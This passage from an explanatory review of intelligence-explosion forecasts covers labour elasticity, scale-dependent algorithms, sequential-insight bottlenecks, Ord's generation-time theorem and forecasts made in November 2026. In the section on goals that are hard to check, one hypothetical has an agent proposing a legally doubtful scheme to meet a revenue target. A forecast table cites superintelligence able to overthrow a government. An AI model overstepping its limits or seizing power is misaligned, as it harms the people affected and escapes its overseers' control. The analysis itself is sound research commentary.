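3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI has to supply more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the increase must be about tenfold.

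Tenfold here means every researcher working ten times as fast, which Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched by hiring any number of people.

The second step depends heavily on the elasticity. The next table shows how much labour would have to increase, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

| Elasticity | Labour needed for software progress twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
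| 2.58 | 3.3 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Assuming labour and compute count equally, if extra labour did make software progress two to three times as fast, the elasticity must be above 0.5. Progress could still be capped at six or thirty times its old pace.

The tenfold figure is well above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for coding agents. On Cotra's assumptions, 2.5 times the labour would make software progress only 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure covers only coding up to June 2026, so AI may have helped much more with other work or improved a lot by the autumn. If neither is true, labour must matter more than Cotra assumes, or AI must have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

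Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for such gains to sustain themselves, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in their productivity in spring 2026. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that comes to about 9% a point, and the true figure is probably lower because people overstate their uplift. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so this rough calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

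### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

If an idea that works on a small model also works on a large one, a company can run thousands of tests that each use little compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson considers whether small-model results carry over to large models to be one of the main points of disagreement about an intelligence explosion.

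In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding others from published research still brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

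Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

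A company with fixed compute couldn't get the full benefit of an algorithm that needs larger models, and it might never discover such an algorithm, because it could look useless in a small test. The result also weakens Forethought's argument based on the past decade. If growing compute produced much of what researchers measured as better algorithms, steady progress doesn't show that large experiments were unnecessary.

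Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories with few chips already do. A leading company could also keep testing ideas at today's scale on its existing chips.

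The study by Gundlach and colleagues is good evidence that past gains depended on scale, but weaker evidence that future gains will have to. They trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. Their study also stops at 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

### Insights that come one after another

Extra copies of an AI are little help if each step of the work depends on the one before. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides a task into routine decisions, which many agents can handle at once, and novel ones, which need fresh judgement. In research, the novel ones form a chain because each insight builds on the results of the last. The speed-up then follows Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing:

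> speed-up = 1 ÷ (novel share + routine share ÷ number of agents)

If 10% of the work is novel and must be done in sequence, ten agents finish about 5 times as fast as one, a hundred finish about 9 times as fast, and adding more can never raise the speedup above 10 times. But a system that thinks a hundred times as fast could get through a year of successive insights in under four days. Liang accepts this and concludes that progress could be fast in calendar time without being fast from the AI's point of view.

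Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this view, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but almost nothing more after the first few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents might get further before they stall.

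However, Liang assumes that insight can't be produced in parallel, and this is only partly true. Suppose there are ten ideas, each of which takes a month to test and has an independent 10% chance of working. One researcher would need ten months to test them all, but ten copies could do it in one month and would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. More copies don't reduce the number of insights that must come one after another, but they can find the next one sooner if there is enough compute to run ten experiments at once.

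The share of decisions that are novel may also fall. If the theory fails, Liang thinks the most likely reason is that agents learn during a task, so decisions that were novel at first become routine within days.

### Goals that are hard to check

AI helps most with research that a computer can score, and progress may soon depend on the parts of research that a computer can't score. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and can't improve the other, the total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help more with making models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of network, which takes more resources to check.

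Long projects make checking more important. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error between checks below one in five, something has to check the work about every 22 steps, or every 4 steps if the agent is only 95% reliable. An automatic test can check the work in seconds, but a person may need hours.

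Some goals are also hard to state in advance. Liang gives the example of telling an agent to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the agent proposes something legally doubtful and the owner realises that this was never acceptable. An instruction to "build a better model" can leave similar conditions unstated.

One good reply is that progress on measurable problems might produce something more general, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples. Another is that AI's judgement is improving. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But public models released later in 2026 failed METR's evaluation-design task, so this limit still applies to some important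 work.

### What faster thinking can't speed up

Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a week of thinking followed by a week-long experiment, and each round depends on the result of the one before. The project takes 20 weeks. A researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in just over 10 weeks, almost all of it spent waiting. Extra chips help only if they shorten the experiments, because the experiments can't run at the same time.

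Faster thinking therefore makes up for the shortage of insight, but it doesn't remove the wait for results. It can reduce the need for compute by finding smaller or better experiments, though it can't show how an algorithm behaves at a scale that is too expensive to test. A fast thinker can quickly check work by reading code or following an argument. Speed makes little difference when the only check is to wait and see whether a research direction succeeds.

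Eth and Davidson think the two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone are fixed compute and months-long training runs. They expect both to slow the explosion, but see plausible ways around them.

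## How fast could the improvement become?

AI could eventually improve many times faster than people could improve it, but the pace almost certainly has a limit. The limit depends mainly on the generation time, which is how long one full round of improvement takes. Ord argues that recent models of an intelligence explosion have neglected generation time, and that including it undermines their most dramatic prediction.

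### Smooth curves and separate rounds

In the growth model, software improves continuously, and each gain immediately speeds up the next. In models of this kind, capability can become infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. It reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 about four days before the end of the year, when it becomes infinite.

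In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a new model can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in small steps. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise accurately, but in AI one step can last months.

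Suppose instead that A changes only once a year, and each round adds A² to it. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth because the percentage gain rises every year. But A always stays finite, and it has only doubled by the end of the first year, when the smooth curve reaches infinity.

### What infinite growth would require

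Ord proves a theorem about when improvement in rounds can produce a singularity. If Tₙ is the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, then:

> capability goes to infinity by a fixed date if and only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Capability can pass every level before a fixed date only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into the time before that date, and their gains add up to more than any limit. If only finitely many rounds fit, and each adds a finite amount, the total gain is finite. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to, say, 50, capability never rises by more than 50. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level before the date.

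If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time (a singularity), however large the gain from each round. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after 25 months, a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These times do have a finite total, so there is a singularity, but only after about a century. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast capability will grow in the next few years.

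A singularity is unlikely in practice because each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. If no round can be shorter than a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and capability stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the percentage gains keep rising. In the smooth models, only a narrow range of formulas produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but Ord concludes that such growth is the default once rounds have a minimum length.

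Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system stops failing, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

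### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that would meet both conditions. It works like Yudkowsky's speed explosion: AI does all the work needed to double the speed of computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the total is:

> 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speed to double every round. If the machines in round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

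Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because new chips have to be made and installed. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. The table compares computer speed in this case and two others.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
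| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | – | about 260,000 times | 64 times |
| 6 years | – | about a billion times | 256 times |

All three cases look the same for the first three and a half years. After that, the pace depends on the minimum time per doubling. Computers get about 4,000 times as fast each year if the minimum is one month, but only four times as fast if it is six months. Neither figure is a forecast, because Solomonoff assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, while chips have needed more and more work and money to improve.

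Ord thinks real progress could go through similar phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off near some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each round improves capability by the same percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly in the fast phase.

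### Some loops take seconds and others take decades

A company can improve its AI in several ways, each with a very different generation time. Ord gives the times for harnesses, new models and chip-making methods; the other two are rough estimates.

| What the AI helps to improve | Time for one round | What limits the gains |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Seconds | The model stays the same |
| An existing model, through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Probably hours to days | It builds on what the model learned in its original training |
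| A new model, trained from scratch | Months | The company has a limited amount of compute |
| A chip design for existing factories | Probably a year or more | Manufacturing methods stay the same |
| A new method of making chips | Decades | Development and construction take a long time |

Even a harness usually takes longer than seconds to improve, because each change has to be tested. AIDE² spent about two hours on each rewrite it tried.

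The fastest loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements. Ord doubts that an agent could take off by repeatedly redesigning its own harness while its model stayed the same, and the experiments with self-improving systems support that doubt. Sustained progress probably depends most on training new models, so each generation would take at least weeks or months unless training runs became much shorter.

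Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could speed up successive training runs, and that the first systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. But a company that shortens its runs gives up some of the improvement it could have made to the model. Suppose new software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The company can train an equally good model in half the time, or keep the run the same length and give the model the equivalent of twice as much training. If it splits the benefit evenly, the run is 29% shorter and the model gets the equivalent of 41% more training. After four such improvements, each split evenly, a four-month run would take one month. The company would also have to speed up testing and repairs, or they would soon take longer than the training.

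Published figures on AI progress usually give a doubling time, which combines the length of a round (its generation time) with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, so a falling doubling time doesn't show that the rounds are getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for their main training runs and for reinforcement learning.

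### Four routes beyond human level

Recursive self-improvement is only one way that AI could get far beyond human ability. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe four. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The four routes could all happen at once:

- **Scaling:** developers give existing kinds of AI more compute. This can produce better thinking through larger models, and it also allows more copies or longer reasoning.
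- **New paradigms:** someone finds a fundamentally different kind of AI, which mainly offers better thinking.
- **Collectives:** large numbers of AI agents work together, so the main advantage is numbers.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up AI research, which can make later systems faster, cheaper to copy or more intelligent.

Scaling could change a great deal even without the fourth route. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Where one copy of an AI can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, better chips and software would cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 after ten years.

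Those figures describe numbers and cost, not how much better the thinking would be. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, capability rises steadily by one step a year. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider either possible, along with anything in between.

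Genewein and colleagues also name several obstacles. High-quality training data could run out, although models might replace it with data from their own experience in simulations and the real world. Current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. More advanced models may need so much compute that companies can't run many copies of them. The researchers expect obstacles like these to slow very fast growth into an S-shaped curve long before the growth becomes infinite, but they don't know when the curve would start to flatten.

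An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several limits. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far below what another design could achieve with the same compute. Ord adds that training data contains little of the knowledge that people don't put into words, so a very intelligent system might still be poor at some skills. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it couldn't make long-range predictions about chaotic systems. An AI "far beyond human ability" could therefore have very different abilities depending on which limit it reached first.

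### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in academia. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data.

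Company researchers mostly expected a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen people, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought coming up with ideas would be harder for AI.

Field and colleagues heard several explanations for the split. Company staff see progress at first hand, but their employers also benefit from bold predictions. Academic culture rewards scepticism, and some academics worried about looking like cranks. The interviews can't show which group is right or how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations or professional contacts. The interviews also took place more than a year before METR reported that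 progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

### Superintelligence within a year?

After METR's report, Cotra extended the trend and got a striking result, which Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes in full. It took about a year's worth of AI progress to go from a modest speed-up to a doubling of the pace. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months, and it should double the pace again. The next doubling then takes three months and the one after that six weeks:

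> 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 12 months

This extrapolation is Solomonoff's series with a shorter first step. Cotra calls it naive and says it depends on METR's estimate being right and AI's effect on the pace of progress continuing to increase smoothly. Progress would eventually stop because software can't become infinitely efficient, though Cotra expects that limit to be very far away.

The smoothness condition matters most. It implies that each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress as the one before. The table shows what happens if later doublings require more progress.

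| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | First doubling | Second | Third | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| One and a half times as much | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 24 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | no end date |
| Three times as much | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | no end date |

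METR's finding covers roughly one doubling, so it can't show which row is right. In the third row, there would be no singularity, but the pace would still double every six months.

The extrapolation also leaves out the time needed to build each model. Suppose that each one takes six months, that only a new model can raise the pace, and that the pace doubles with every year's worth of progress at the old pace. Starting at twice the old pace, the company makes a year's worth of progress in the first six months, so the next model raises the pace to four times the old one. The following six months bring two years' worth, which raises it to sixteen times. The company therefore makes three years' worth of progress in the first year, not an infinite amount, and another eight years' worth in the six months after that. The delay makes a large difference to the first year but doesn't prevent an explosion.

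### Forecasts made in November 2026

Many people brought their forecasts forward after METR's report, but some were forecasting different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz forecasts the same milestone in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and thinks some people are overreacting. Other forecasts are about AI that outperforms people at everything. Häggström quotes one from Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) contains another, from the head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation. Patel gives his own in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares the views of Daniel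 Kokotajlo, a co-author of Lifland's forecast, and the researcher Ege Erdil.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Shlegeris | AI much smarter than people in every way | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
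| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

These forecasts combine calculation with a lot of judgement. Lifland and colleagues put METR's estimate into a model of AI progress and then adjusted the result. Shlegeris also used METR's estimate, along with mathematical models. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who instead extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Several of these forecasts use evidence from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

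Forecasters had also underestimated the recent speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but it isn't evidence that the acceleration will continue.

People who agree on when AI will match human researchers may still disagree about how soon the world will change. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring this by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into one calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work in those fields. Even if software improved very fast, the number could still be low because laboratories and factories might not keep up.

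### The case for a slower pace

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted METR's conclusions but later became more doubtful. One objection is that METR's measurements of AI's effect on AI research don't show that automated research would soon lead to superintelligence. An AI that excelled at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering to match the best experts in those fields, and that data could take a long time to collect.

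Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to the trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. Experiment compute could therefore plausibly explain some of the acceleration attributed to AI, but there is no public figure for how much Anthropic's grew.

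The third objection is that staff exaggerate how much AI speeds them up. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true figures to be somewhat higher. The comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. But asking researchers to choose between AI and colleagues is probably a better test than asking them how many times faster AI makes them.

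These objections affect when an explosion happens more than whether it happens. Suppose that a year's worth of progress raises the pace by only 10%, and that every further year's worth does the same. The first then takes about 11 months, the second about 10, and the whole infinite series takes ten years. So if Cotra's smoothness condition holds, a much smaller effect from AI delays the singularity from one year to ten but doesn't prevent it. If each further 10% takes at least 10% more progress than the last, the steps stop getting shorter and the singularity never arrives.

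The main disagreement is whether equal amounts of progress will keep speeding up research by the same percentage. Cotra's extrapolation assumes they will. Tadepalli finds it plausible that gains will become harder to get once AI has to master work outside AI research, where data is scarce and success is harder to measure.
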